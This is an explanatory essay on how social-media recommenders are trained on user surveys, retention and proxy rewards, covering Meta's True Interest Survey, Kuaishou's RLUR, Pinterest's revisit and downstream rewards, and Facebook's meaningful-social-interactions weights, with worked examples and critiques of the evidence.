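The survey model is a small layer on top of the main ranking model. It combines the main model's predictions, such as the chance of a like, with some features of the user and the video to estimate the probability that the user would report a good match. Since the main model has already learned from a very large amount of behavior, the small layer only has to learn how behavior relates to the survey answer. Its output enters the value function, which gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and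 demotes those with a low one. Meta also uses the survey model at an earlier stage, to decide which videos become candidates for ranking.

Meta compared the model with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests.

| Measure | What it means | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of actual matches that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
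| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Social Media Today reported that Meta's "alignment with true user interests" had risen from 48.3 percent to more than 70 percent, but this compares the old precision with the new accuracy. Precision rose from 48.3 to 63.2 percent, so users still disagreed with more than a third of the matches the new model predicted.

Meta does not state how often users reported a match, but the three measures imply a rate of about 39 percent in both columns. In 1,000 rated videos, there would be about 393 matches. The old rules would have picked out about 369 videos, of which about 178 were matches, while the new model would have picked out about 411, of which about 260 were matches. The new model is a real improvement, but the old rules were a very weak baseline, because always predicting "no match" would have been right about 61 percent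 of the time, slightly more often than they were.

In Meta's A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.84 percent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, and integrity violations (content that breaks Meta's rules) fell by 0.34 percent. The changes in ratings and engagement are several times larger than Kuaishou's, but the results are hard to compare because Meta doesn't say how long the test ran or which actions count toward total engagement. Meta also reports that every use of the model improved its most important retention measures, but gives no figures.

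### Asking whether people will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues reasoned that a platform that wants people to return should ask them about returning, rather than about the value of the video they just saw, as existing surveys do. After interviewing eight people to check that their new question made sense, they collected 63,708 answers to it in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they collected 76,263 answers to "Was this video worth your time?" and 58,872 to the interest question from the True Interest Survey.

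They then tried to predict whether each person would return the next day and watch more than a minimal amount of video. Their model already used the person's activity on the same day and over the previous 28 days, response to the video, age group and time on the platform, along with the video's topic. They measured how much adding one survey answer improved the predictions.

| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
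|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Among people with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

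Unsurprisingly, people who expect to come back do so more often. Someone who plans to delete the app tomorrow will answer "very unlikely" whatever video is on the screen. To rank videos, a company needs to know whether showing a person one video instead of another would change their chance of returning, and comparing different people can't establish that.

A question can also fail this prediction test and still work in a ranking system. The interest question added nothing significant here, yet Meta reports that ranking by predicted answers to it improved retention. One answer about one video may be almost useless for predicting whether the person will return the next day, but a system that uses such answers to change hundreds of recommendations could have a small effect on how often people return.

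To put their question into the ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely" for a given video. They left neutral answers out of the training because including them made the model worse at telling the two sides apart. The predictions then adjust the existing score:

$\text{score}_{\text{final}}=\text{score}_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,[\hat p>0.76]-\beta\,[\hat p<0.38]\,(0.38-\hat p)$

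Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the boost and the demotion, and the researchers do not publish them. If $\alpha$ were 0.05 and $\beta$ were 0.5, videos with a $\hat p$ of 0.8 and 0.95 would both gain 0.05. A video at 0.5 would keep its score, one at 0.3 would lose 0.04, and one at 0.1 would lose 0.14.

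The boost is the same for every video above its threshold, while the demotion grows as the predicted survey answer gets worse. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80 percent of predictions above it would be correct. They accepted 60 percent for demotions, so about two in five demoted videos could be ones users would have rated favorably.

The researchers ran a 14-day A/B test on a large, unnamed platform. Sessions per user rose by 0.030 (95 percent confidence interval 0.004 to 0.056). They label all their results as percentage-point changes, but sessions are a count, so they probably mean percent. In that case, the test group had about three extra sessions for every 10,000 in the control group. The like rate rose by 0.169 and the skip rate fell by 0.188.

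Complaints fell by much more. Reported content went down by 1.36, negative feedback by 1.527 and "not interested" responses by 2.6. However, the survey model's inputs include signs of negative feedback, so it could reduce complaints partly by avoiding videos that were likely to cause them. Engineers might have achieved some of this reduction by penalizing those videos directly, without a survey. The published results include no survey answers from the test, so they don't show whether users became more likely to say they would return.

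### Finding what people don't want to see

TikTok's system is designed to detect bad experiences more than good ones. People who answer that a video is unsuitable, or suitable only for adults, see a second page where they can give a reason, such as that it is sexually suggestive, disgusting, hateful, violent, spammy or just uninteresting. Yu and colleagues argue that recommenders tend to neglect this kind of information because people give far more positive signals than negative ones. They attribute this imbalance partly to the buttons for complaining being hard to find.

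Their model estimates the probability of each answer separately, and the value function includes each estimate as an extra weighted term. Most of these answers are complaints. A negative weight on "sexually suggestive" lowers a video's score for viewers who would probably object to it, while others may still see it. YouTube's demotion of borderline videos instead applies one judgment of the video to all viewers.

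Because survey answers are scarce, Yu and colleagues first train a "teacher" model on the real ones. The teacher then estimates how the user would have answered for every video view, and a "student" model learns from these estimates and does the ranking. This gives the student far more training data, but it can also learn the teacher's mistakes. The researchers check the student against reports and dislikes, which tend to accompany survey answers that a video is inappropriate. They cannot check it properly against the survey answers themselves, because hardly anyone answers about several videos in a short time.

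After TikTok launched the system, reports fell by 1.75 percent, dislikes by 2.57 percent and the share of survey answers in which people called a video inappropriate by 2.06 percent. In a longer test of one earlier improvement to the network, retention rose by 0.01 percent. Yu and colleagues also mention gains in daily active users, but they give no other figure for retention. They acknowledge that some people may answer surveys at random.

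### How the wording changes the answer

Companies can get quite different answers about the same post by changing the question. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They saw the same with "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Survey researchers have long asked indirect questions about other people when respondents would rather not answer about themselves. TikTok's suitability question is similarly indirect, since a viewer may enjoy a video and still think it doesn't belong on the platform.

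The answers a survey offers also matter. Since most people pick 4 or 5 on an ordinary five-point scale, YouTube once offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". The four favorable options can separate a decent video from an exceptional one, but the scale can't separate a mediocre video from a terrible one, a distinction Kuaishou and TikTok need if they want to reduce bad experiences.

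Different questions also favor different kinds of video. In the data from Bakhshi and colleagues, for subjects such as learning and do-it-yourself projects, the expected likelihood of returning had a correlation of 0.69 with "worth your time" and 0.55 with interest. For celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlations were 0.51 with "worth your time" and 0.65 with interest. A company that switched from one question to the other could therefore change the mix of repair tutorials and celebrity clips it recommends, even if viewers' opinions of the videos stayed the same.

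Because wording has such effects, a company can choose the question that gives the results it wants. Several platforms at the workshop had tried different wordings until they found one whose answers agreed with their existing quality scores. This can be a sensible check that users recognize the same problems as the company's raters. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can also look for an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

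Bakhshi and colleagues also used retention as the standard, testing which of three questions best predicted whether people came back. Yu and colleagues mention, without giving a figure, that the share of people who say they like TikTok's videos correlates strongly with the number of daily users. At the workshop, several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Others did not, and the result depended on the survey's wording and how the company defined retention.

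### Do users and companies gain together?

The companies interpret these results to mean that better recommendations satisfy people, who then spend more time and come back. Kuaishou's test and Meta's True Interest Survey both found more favorable answers and more engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues make the strongest claim, concluding that this approach "can resolve longstanding trade-offs between growth and responsibility". The best evidence for a real benefit is the drop in complaints, because reporting a video or pressing "not interested" takes some effort. If people do so less often while watching as much or more, something probably improved for them.

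A skeptic can accept all of this and still think the survey has become a tool for retention. Zhang and colleagues state that the primary goal of recommendation models is to boost engagement, and present questionnaires as a possible way to increase clicks. Li and colleagues list time in the app and seven-day retention among their "user satisfaction metrics". If longer visits count as satisfaction by definition, a rise in viewing time isn't independent evidence that users benefited.

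The two published versions of *Retentive Relevance* illustrate the same problem. In the October 2025 version, the researchers wrote that clicks and likes fail to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the version presented at a 2026 conference, Bakhshi and colleagues wrote instead that clicks and likes fail to capture whether a recommendation "supports future return to the platform", and added that a next-day prediction and a 14-day test do not establish any longer-run value to users. The new wording describes the evidence more accurately, although the title still refers to "Long-Term User Value".

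The companies' tests of their surveys don't settle the matter either, because they compare the answers only with what people do on the platform. As evidence that their question works, Li and colleagues report that people who answer "satisfied" also engage with the video more than they usually do. Bakhshi and colleagues consider their question valuable because the answers overlap very little with engagement and predict whether people return. These are reasonable checks, but neither uses a measure from outside the platform, such as whether people think a week later that they spent their time well.

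Launch tests that reject changes that lower engagement also affect which results get published. Suppose two changes each raise satisfied survey answers by 1 percent, but one raises time in the app by 0.4 percent and the other lowers it by 0.4 percent. If only the first passes, and the engineers write a paper about the system that went live, readers will see satisfaction and time rise together. They will not learn that the other change raised satisfaction just as much while reducing time in the app.

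None of these companies describes keeping a survey-based change that reduced the time people spent. YouTube came close when it demoted tabloid videos. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it kept the change although watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks. Watch time later recovered, so YouTube did not have to decide whether to accept a permanent loss.

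## How can a recommender be trained to make users return?

A company already records every visit, so it can train a recommender directly on users' returns without asking them whether they will come back. In 2023, engineers at Kuaishou described a system that does this. Researchers at Google and Pinterest instead looked for early behavior that tends to precede a return, then rewarded the recommender for producing it.

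### Why returns are hard to learn from

Users return some time after a recommendation, and a lasting change in how often they visit can take months. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed about 2 million people who seldom visited a platform with billions of users. After five months, only about 2.3 percent had become frequent visitors. When the researchers extended the period to ten months, the median time to become a frequent visitor was 14 weeks.

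Whether users return also depends on many things besides the recommendations. *AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that on one short-video platform, the average chance that a user would come back the next day was about 70 percent in one week and 81 percent in another. The paper found no clear pattern in how behavior changed from day to day. An A/B test can account for such changes because both groups are measured over the same week. But a system that learns from its own logs may attribute a rise caused by a holiday or a big news story to its latest recommendations.

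*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) compares crediting a user's return to particular videos with the game of Go, where it is hard to tell how much each move contributed to the result. Crediting a return is harder in one respect, because the user may have come back for reasons unrelated to the videos.

### Training on the time until the next visit

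Cai and colleagues built a system for Kuaishou called RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention). Like Google's experiment with predicted ratings, it uses reinforcement learning, but it picks the weights in the value function rather than picking videos directly. It can pick new weights for each user at each moment.

A session starts when someone opens the app and ends when they leave. During the session, the app sends requests that each return six videos. For each request, RLUR receives a description called the state, which contains the user's age, gender and location, a summary of their past behavior, the videos from the last three requests and how the user responded to them, the context of the request, and features of the candidate videos.

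RLUR's action is a list of eight numbers between 0 and 4. Each number multiplies one prediction about a video: watch time, a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment, or a visit to a personal page. The sum of these products is the video's score, and the user gets the six videos with the highest scores.

The goal is to choose weights that minimize

$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}\,T(s_i)$

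where $T(s_i)$ is the time between the last request of session $i$ and the first request of the next one. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95, so each later wait counts 5 percent less than the one before. For someone who always stays away for 10 hours, the sum is 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200 hours. Shortening every absence to 9 hours would reduce it to 180.

The discount factor of 0.95 applies between sessions but not between requests in the same session. If it applied to every request, the first request in a session of 50 would get only about 8 percent (0.95^49) of the credit for a quick return.

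The method trains two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates how much waiting time lies ahead if the system uses certain weights in a certain state. The actor chooses the weights, and training moves it toward choices for which the critic's estimates are lower. The critic is trained so that its estimate at one request matches its estimate at the next. At the end of a session, its estimate should match the actual wait plus 0.95 times its estimate for the next session. Over many sessions, the waits come to influence the estimates for much earlier requests.

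### Making the waiting times usable

Raw waiting times mostly reveal who the user is. Someone who opens the app ten times a day will return soon whatever it shows, so Cai and colleagues divide each wait by a prediction of how long that wait would normally be. They find the time $T_{60}$ within which 60 percent of returns happen, then train a model to predict the chance $p$ that the user will return sooner than that. The normalized wait is

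$r=\min\left(\frac{T}{(1-p)\,T_{60}},\;3\right)$

The denominator is the lowest the expected wait could be. If there is a $1-p$ chance of waiting at least $T_{60}$, the average wait can't be less than $(1-p)T_{60}$.

Suppose $T_{60}$ is 20 hours. For a regular user with a 90 percent chance of returning within 20 hours, the denominator is 2 hours, so a return after 4 hours scores 2. For an occasional user with a 20 percent chance, the denominator is 16 hours, so a return after 16 hours scores 1. Lower scores are better, so the 4-hour absence counts as worse. Capping the score at 3 keeps rare long absences from dominating the training, but it also gives the regular user the same score after 6 hours away as after a month.

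Heavy and light users also have different habits, and heavy users' data could dominate training. Cai and colleagues therefore train a separate policy for each group.

The system also receives helper rewards, so that it has something to learn from before the session ends. After every request, it earns a reward for the seconds the user spent watching and for each like, follow, comment and share. It also gets a bonus when a user's history is unlike earlier ones, to encourage exploration. A second critic estimates these rewards, and the actor tries to increase them while reducing the waits between visits.

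Cai and colleagues give the two goals equal weight but don't say whether they rescale watch time. They count it in seconds, while the waiting score for a whole session can't exceed 3. Without rescaling, the actor might gain far more from keeping people watching than from bringing them back sooner.

The researchers first tried RLUR in a simulator built from a public dataset of short-video sessions. A standard method for setting weights, the cross-entropy method, produced next-day retention of 58.7 percent. A version of RLUR trained only on waiting times reached 60.1 percent, and the full version reached 61.8 percent. The normalization, helper rewards and other additions therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement, though the test doesn't separate their effects.

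In the live test on Kuaishou, the control group again got weights from the cross-entropy method, which tries many sets of weights and searches further around the best ones. These were the differences after about 100 days.

| Measure | RLUR compared with control |
|---|---|
| App opens | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Next-day retention | +0.053% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.063% |

Cai and colleagues consider a change of 0.1 percent in daily users or 0.01 percent in retention statistically significant on platforms of this size. The gains were small for most of the first 80 days and then rose sharply, so a two-week launch test would have missed most of them. App opens rose more than twice as much as daily users, which means some of the extra opens came from people who would have used the app that day anyway.

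In the test, the full method worked better than Kuaishou's earlier way of setting weights. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding returns, because no group used the same networks with only the engagement rewards.

### What followed at Kuaishou

Kuaishou launched RLUR in full, and its engineers then looked for methods that cope better with changing user behavior. In AURO, Xue and colleagues add a network that summarizes how well the current policy is likely to do in a given state, so the policy can adjust when users start to behave differently. AURO also tries out unusual weights more cautiously, by generating several options and discarding those the critic rates poorly. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) replaces the critic's waiting-time estimates with a model of how likely each path through a session is to end in a good outcome. In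 March 2026, *SaFRO*, a ranking method for Kuaishou's search results, still used RLUR and AURO as baselines.

Retention also became a standard test for systems that Kuaishou built in other ways. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model that matched the company's multi-stage recommender. The engineers judged it mainly by time in the app and seven-day retention, and they used the same two measures for its successor, OneRec-V2. According to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), likes, follows, comments and forwards rose by 9.6 to 29.2 percent, but views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7 percent on the main app and 36.7 percent on a lighter version. Viewers can keep returning for some time while new creators lose their audience.

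The gains in retention have remained very small. *ConAlign* (2026) reports a 0.069 percent rise in daily users and notes that most changes to a mature recommender have a negligible or negative effect on long-term engagement. *SWIM* (2026) reports a 0.048 percent rise in seven-day retention and a 0.351 percent rise in time spent.

Companies can also make such numbers sound larger than they are. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a 0.021 percent gain in weekly retention and says a gain of this size means "millions of additional active users". But 0.02 percent of Kuaishou's 400 million daily users is 80,000 people.

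### Rewarding early signs of a return

A company can reward its recommender for user behavior that predicts return visits, instead of waiting for the visits themselves. Wang and colleagues at Google looked for behavior in the first four weeks that distinguished the minority of people who became frequent visitors from the rest. They measured how varied people's viewing was, how often people repeated an item, how much of each item they finished, and how soon they came back to particular pages.

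The model scored a person who became a frequent visitor above one who did not about 69 percent of the time. Within groups of people who had started with similar amounts of viewing, this fell to between 57 and 63 percent, so the model's accuracy came partly from differences in how much people already watched. The variety of topics and the time between visits to the homepage remained useful signals in most of the groups.

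The researchers measured variety by entropy, $D=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of a person's viewing that belongs to topic $i$. Entropy is zero if everything is on one topic and grows as viewing spreads across more topics. They then changed the recommender's original reward $R^o$ to

$R=R^{o}\times e^{\,5(D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}})}$

If each video has a single topic, a viewer who has watched nine football videos and one cooking video in the past two weeks has an entropy of 0.33. Watching a gardening video would raise it to 0.60, which multiplies the reward for that video by almost four. A tenth football video would lower the entropy to 0.30 and reduce the reward by about 10 percent. The recommender still gets no reward for a gardening video that the viewer ignores.

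In a separate test, the researchers multiplied the reward by 11 if the user came back to the homepage within a set time and then watched something for a long time. Visits rose in both live tests. With the homepage reward, most of the increase came from people who had rarely visited. These results are much better evidence for the two signals than the predictions are, because random assignment rules out that the people in the test group would have visited more anyway.

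### When can a proxy stand in for retention?

Economists have the same problem when they want to know how a training program affects earnings nine years later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into a single prediction of the late outcome:

$\mu(s,x)=E[\,Y \mid S=s,\;X=x\,]$

Here $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ the early signals and $X$ what was known about the person beforehand. A company could estimate $\mu$ from old records, for example by finding how many users with a certain pattern of clicks and saves were still active two months later. In a new A/B test, it would observe only the early signals, calculate $\mu$ for each user and compare the two groups' averages.

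The comparison gives the true long-term effect under three conditions. The first is that assignment to the groups is random, or as good as random given $X$, which an A/B test ensures. The second, called surrogacy, is that the early signals capture everything about the change that matters for the late outcome. Formally, the version a person got, $W$, must be independent of $Y$ given $S$ and $X$. The third, which Athey and colleagues call comparability, is that people with the same signals and background have the same late outcomes in the old records as in the new test.

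Optimizing a proxy can break these conditions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where industry researchers discussed an example. Suppose people who use an app seven days after joining an experiment are more likely to be active on day 60, and a team exploits this by sending everyone a notification on day 7. The result could look like this, with invented numbers for 10,000 users:

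| | Opened on day 7 | Share of these active on day 60 | Did not open on day 7 | Share of these active on day 60 | Total active on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | 4,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Prediction with notification | 5,000 | 60% | 5,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Result with notification | 5,000 | 52% | 5,000 | 20% | 3,600 |

The notification brings in 1,000 extra people on day 7. The proxy predicts that 60 percent of them will still be active on day 60, but they only tapped a notification, so just 20 percent are, the same rate as before. The predicted gain of 400 users doesn't happen. If the notification also annoys 200 people who would have stayed and they delete the app, the number of users active on day 60 falls to 3,400.

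Among people who opened the app on day 7, those who got the notification are less likely to stay than those who did not, so surrogacy has failed. Opening the app still predicts retention in the new data, where 52 percent of people who opened it on day 7 are active on day 60, compared with 20 percent of those who did not. A proxy can therefore still correlate with retention after it has stopped being a useful target.

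### Do proxies work in practice?

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked Netflix's proxies against 200 past A/B tests of personalization algorithms, which compared 1,098 versions with a control. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days. Conclusions from the prediction agreed with those from the full period about 95 percent of the time. Of the versions predicted to be better, 79 percent had a significant benefit over 63 days, and these made up 65 percent of all the versions that did. None of the versions predicted to be better proved significantly harmful.

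That is encouraging, but the 95 percent is high partly because about 79 percent of the versions had no significant effect over 63 days. A rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right that often. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used for the prediction. Two months may also be too short to reveal slow harm like that from clickbait in Facebook's holdout.

Most of the 26 experts at the workshop agreed that an effect rarely changes from positive to negative over time. Sigerson and colleagues list three exceptions, including changes to the quality or relevance of content. Facebook saw such a reversal when it began to send people only its more relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Proxies are therefore least reliable for changes that might make a feed better for its users, such as removing tempting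 but poor content.

In ordinary usage records, the feed's effect is mixed up with differences between users, so the experts prefer to learn proxies from past experiments. But if chance puts slightly more heavy users in one group of an experiment, that group will have both more clicks and more returns, even if the two versions are identical. Across many small experiments, clicks will then seem to cause returns. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the clicks in one half with the returns in the other, because the chance differences in the two halves are unrelated.

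Few companies have run enough long experiments to learn from, and those experiments are not typical because teams usually stop a test early if the results look bad. The workshop's main conclusion was that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

### Saves, revisits and deeper sessions at Pinterest

Pinterest has tried two sets of proxies for whether users return. Its users browse images and videos called Pins and save the ones they like. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Save, Revisit, Retain* that when people go back to a saved Pin, it has given them a reason to return. They trained the ranking model to predict whether a user would save a Pin and then look at it again, and added that prediction to the value function with 1.27 times the weight of a save.

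Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of saving Pin A and an 8 percent chance of saving Pin B. One in ten people who save A go back to it, compared with half of those who save B. If a save has a weight of 1 and a return has a weight of 1.27, A scores 0.10 + 1.27 × 0.01 = 0.113 and B scores 0.08 + 1.27 × 0.04 = 0.131, so B ranks first although the user is less likely to save it.

The researchers counted a revisit if a user clicked a saved Pin within seven days or saw it again on the day they saved it. Same-day views equaled about 26 percent of saves, and clicks within a week equaled 9 percent. Most of the revisits the model learned to predict were therefore same-day views, which can happen without the user coming back to Pinterest.

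The method still raised retention. In a two-month A/B test with about 12 million users in each group, it increased the number of active users by about 0.1 percent, time spent by 0.39 percent and saves by 0.94 percent. Jiang and colleagues point out that people who revisit a Pin soon may already be more active. The A/B test shows that the new ranking increased activity, but not that the revisits were the reason.

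With the new prediction, saves also rose most for topics with high predicted revisits, such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and fell for some of the topics with the lowest, including finance and health. Practical topics such as parenting and crafts had many saves but few revisits. Someone who saves advice on a child's fever may have been served very well even if they never need it again, but the revisit prediction doesn't count that benefit.

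In July 2026, another Pinterest team published a broader method in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026). The team studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks. About 4 percent of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team tested hundreds of signals to find which ones came before this change.

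People who scroll past more Pins do more of everything, so the researchers divided the count of each action by the number of Pins a person saw and compared the result with that person's own recent average. After this adjustment, saving Pins, following one related Pin to the next and exploring several subjects in depth were still good signs that a person would return. Clicking on Pins and lightly sampling many subjects had also seemed to be good signs, but became bad ones after the adjustment.

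The team turned these findings into three rewards. One adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation, giving less weight to later ones. Another favors Pins that get someone interested in an unfamiliar subject. The third penalizes Pins that people open and close almost at once without doing anything further.

The first version of the penalty applied to any Pin that a user closed within one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention was falling among less active users. Further analysis found that the chance of a frequent user taking further action rose sharply once they had kept a Pin open for about a second, but for less active users this happened at about half a second. The penalty had therefore counted some of their ordinary viewing as dislike. When the team lowered the limit to half a second for less active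 users, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups. Time spent rose by 0.35 percent, and people hid and reported fewer Pins.

### Engagement ranking also brings people back

All of these systems reward engagement in some form. RLUR only controls how eight predictions about what the user will do with a video are combined, and one of its helper rewards is watch time. At Pinterest, the proxies for retention are mostly saves, downloads and longer sessions. In both companies' tests, people spent more time as well as returning more.

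This fits older evidence from feeds that don't rank by predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where several platforms said they had kept some users on a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often, and the differences lasted for months or years. The published figures cover time spent and posts seen, but not returns.

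| Platform | Comparison | Result with the more chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | 3% less time, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time |
| Twitter | Group kept on a chronological feed from 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement. The ranked feeds also used quality scores and many other terms, while the chronological ones usually had some filters for quality and variety. The tests also measured only the effect on viewers. If everyone had switched to a chronological feed, people might have posted different things.

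Even so, moving from a chronological feed to one ranked by engagement appears to increase both engagement and retention. The two conflict mainly when a company already ranks by engagement and has to decide whether to keep some clickbait or send a few more notifications. A retention objective can correct those choices if the company waits long enough to see the harm to retention.

### What the reward leaves out

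Cai and colleagues write that retention reflects user satisfaction, but RLUR's reward measures only the time until the next visit. Two people might each reopen Kuaishou after 20 minutes, one to check a step in a recipe and the other because they had put the phone away to sleep and couldn't leave it alone. If the system expected the same wait from both, it gets the same reward for both, and it would get a better one if they had come back after 10 minutes. A shorter wait always improves the reward, however often someone already returns, although, according to *SWIM*, Kuaishou's users already spend an average of more than two hours a day in the app.

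The helper rewards don't separate these people either, since the one who can't sleep may watch for longer. Pinterest's penalty for quickly closed Pins detects boredom or dislike, but someone can be absorbed for an hour and regret it afterwards. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests using external surveys of regret to check whether a platform is serving people's long-term preferences. None of the retention systems described here includes such a survey in its reward, so a recommender that brought people back against their own wishes would score as well as one they were glad to return to.

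## What did Facebook's meaningful-interactions metric reward?

Facebook's best-known change of objective also began with a worry that people could spend hours on a feed without benefiting. In January 2018 the company announced that it would prioritize posts that got people talking to each other, using a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know how MSI worked mainly because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to Congress and the US financial regulator in 2021.

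### Two reasons for the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said publicly that he had told product teams to stop concentrating on relevant content and instead help people have more meaningful interactions (Fortune, 2018). He cited research that passively consuming media, especially video, was not as good for people's well-being as interacting with others. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, made the same case in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), promising more opportunities for people to interact with those they care about. Zuckerberg expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, and he presented this as a sacrifice that would bring long-term benefits.

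Inside Facebook, employees also discussed their fear that people would eventually leave the platform. Hagey and Horwitz report in the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, the text and photos that people write and take themselves, had been declining for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped it.

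A Facebook data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that video and other professional material was crowding out posts by ordinary people. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation in which another employee argued that ranking itself was partly to blame. Because a ranked feed hides posts that don't interest them, the employee argued, people can accept distant acquaintances as friends without having to see their posts. They then have hundreds of such friends and become less willing to post anything personal. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

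The two reasons are compatible. An employee in a training video gave both, mentioning an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and adding that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. But the reasons call for different evidence of success. Counting comments is enough if a company only wants more of them, but if it wants to improve well-being, it has to find out whether the people commenting are better off.

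### How Facebook chose the weights

Facebook's News Feed team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and wanted a working measure by the end of the year. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 21 that lists the points for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
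| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same figures, except that they put some event replies at 30. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that reflected how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

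To set these numbers in little over a month, employees surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that who was interacting mattered more than how they interacted, which helped Facebook adjust the multipliers. Many people also placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave a reshare with a few words of text 30 points, the same as a long comment from a friend.

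The other main source for the weights was a set of experiments in which Facebook had given some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. Employees used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights therefore partly reflect how well an interaction gets people to post again, which was the staff's concern. That goal is reasonable, but someone may post again because a comment pleased them or because it insulted them and they wanted to reply.

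A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested the new scale three times before launch, at various strengths, on some users. She said MSI was not a "sea change", since Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in ranking. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, thought the preparation was quite limited. The note mentions asking people only about types of feedback, not about the content of posts or comments.

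### A family photo against a political argument

MSI had two uses. As a metric, it counted interactions that had already happened, so managers could see whether a change had produced more of them. As part of the value function, it worked with predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay reconstructs the ranking formula as, in essence,

$\text{MSI}(u,i)=m\sum_a w_a\Pr(a\mid u,i)$

This is the usual weighted sum of predicted actions, multiplied by $m$, the closeness of the viewer to the person who posted.

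Suppose a viewer's feed could show either a cousin's photo of a new baby or a disputed post about immigration. The chances below are invented, but the points come from the December note.

| Predicted action | Chance, photo | Points, photo | Chance, political post | Points, political post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 30% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Reaction emoji | 8% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Reshare without text | 0% | 0 | 4% | 0.20 |
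| Significant comment | 2% | 0.60 | 8% | 2.40 |
| Reshare with text | 0% | 0 | 2% | 0.60 |
| Total before closeness | | 1.30 | | 3.75 |

The viewer is six times as likely to like the photo, but the political post scores nearly three times as much. Even if the viewer were certain to like the photo, its score would reach only 2.00. Most people have little to say about a baby photo beyond "So cute!", which is too short to count as a significant comment. On the political post, a comment like "You have no idea what you're talking about" passes the five-word test.

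Facebook meant the closeness multiplier to protect posts like the photo. If a cousin gets a multiplier of 1 and the political post comes from a stranger, the post's score falls to 3.75 × 0.3, or about 1.13, and the photo ranks higher. If the post comes from a member of the viewer's group, it scores 1.88 and ranks above the photo. If another cousin reshares the post and Facebook treats it as that cousin's, the multiplier no longer lowers its score, and it gets the full 3.75.

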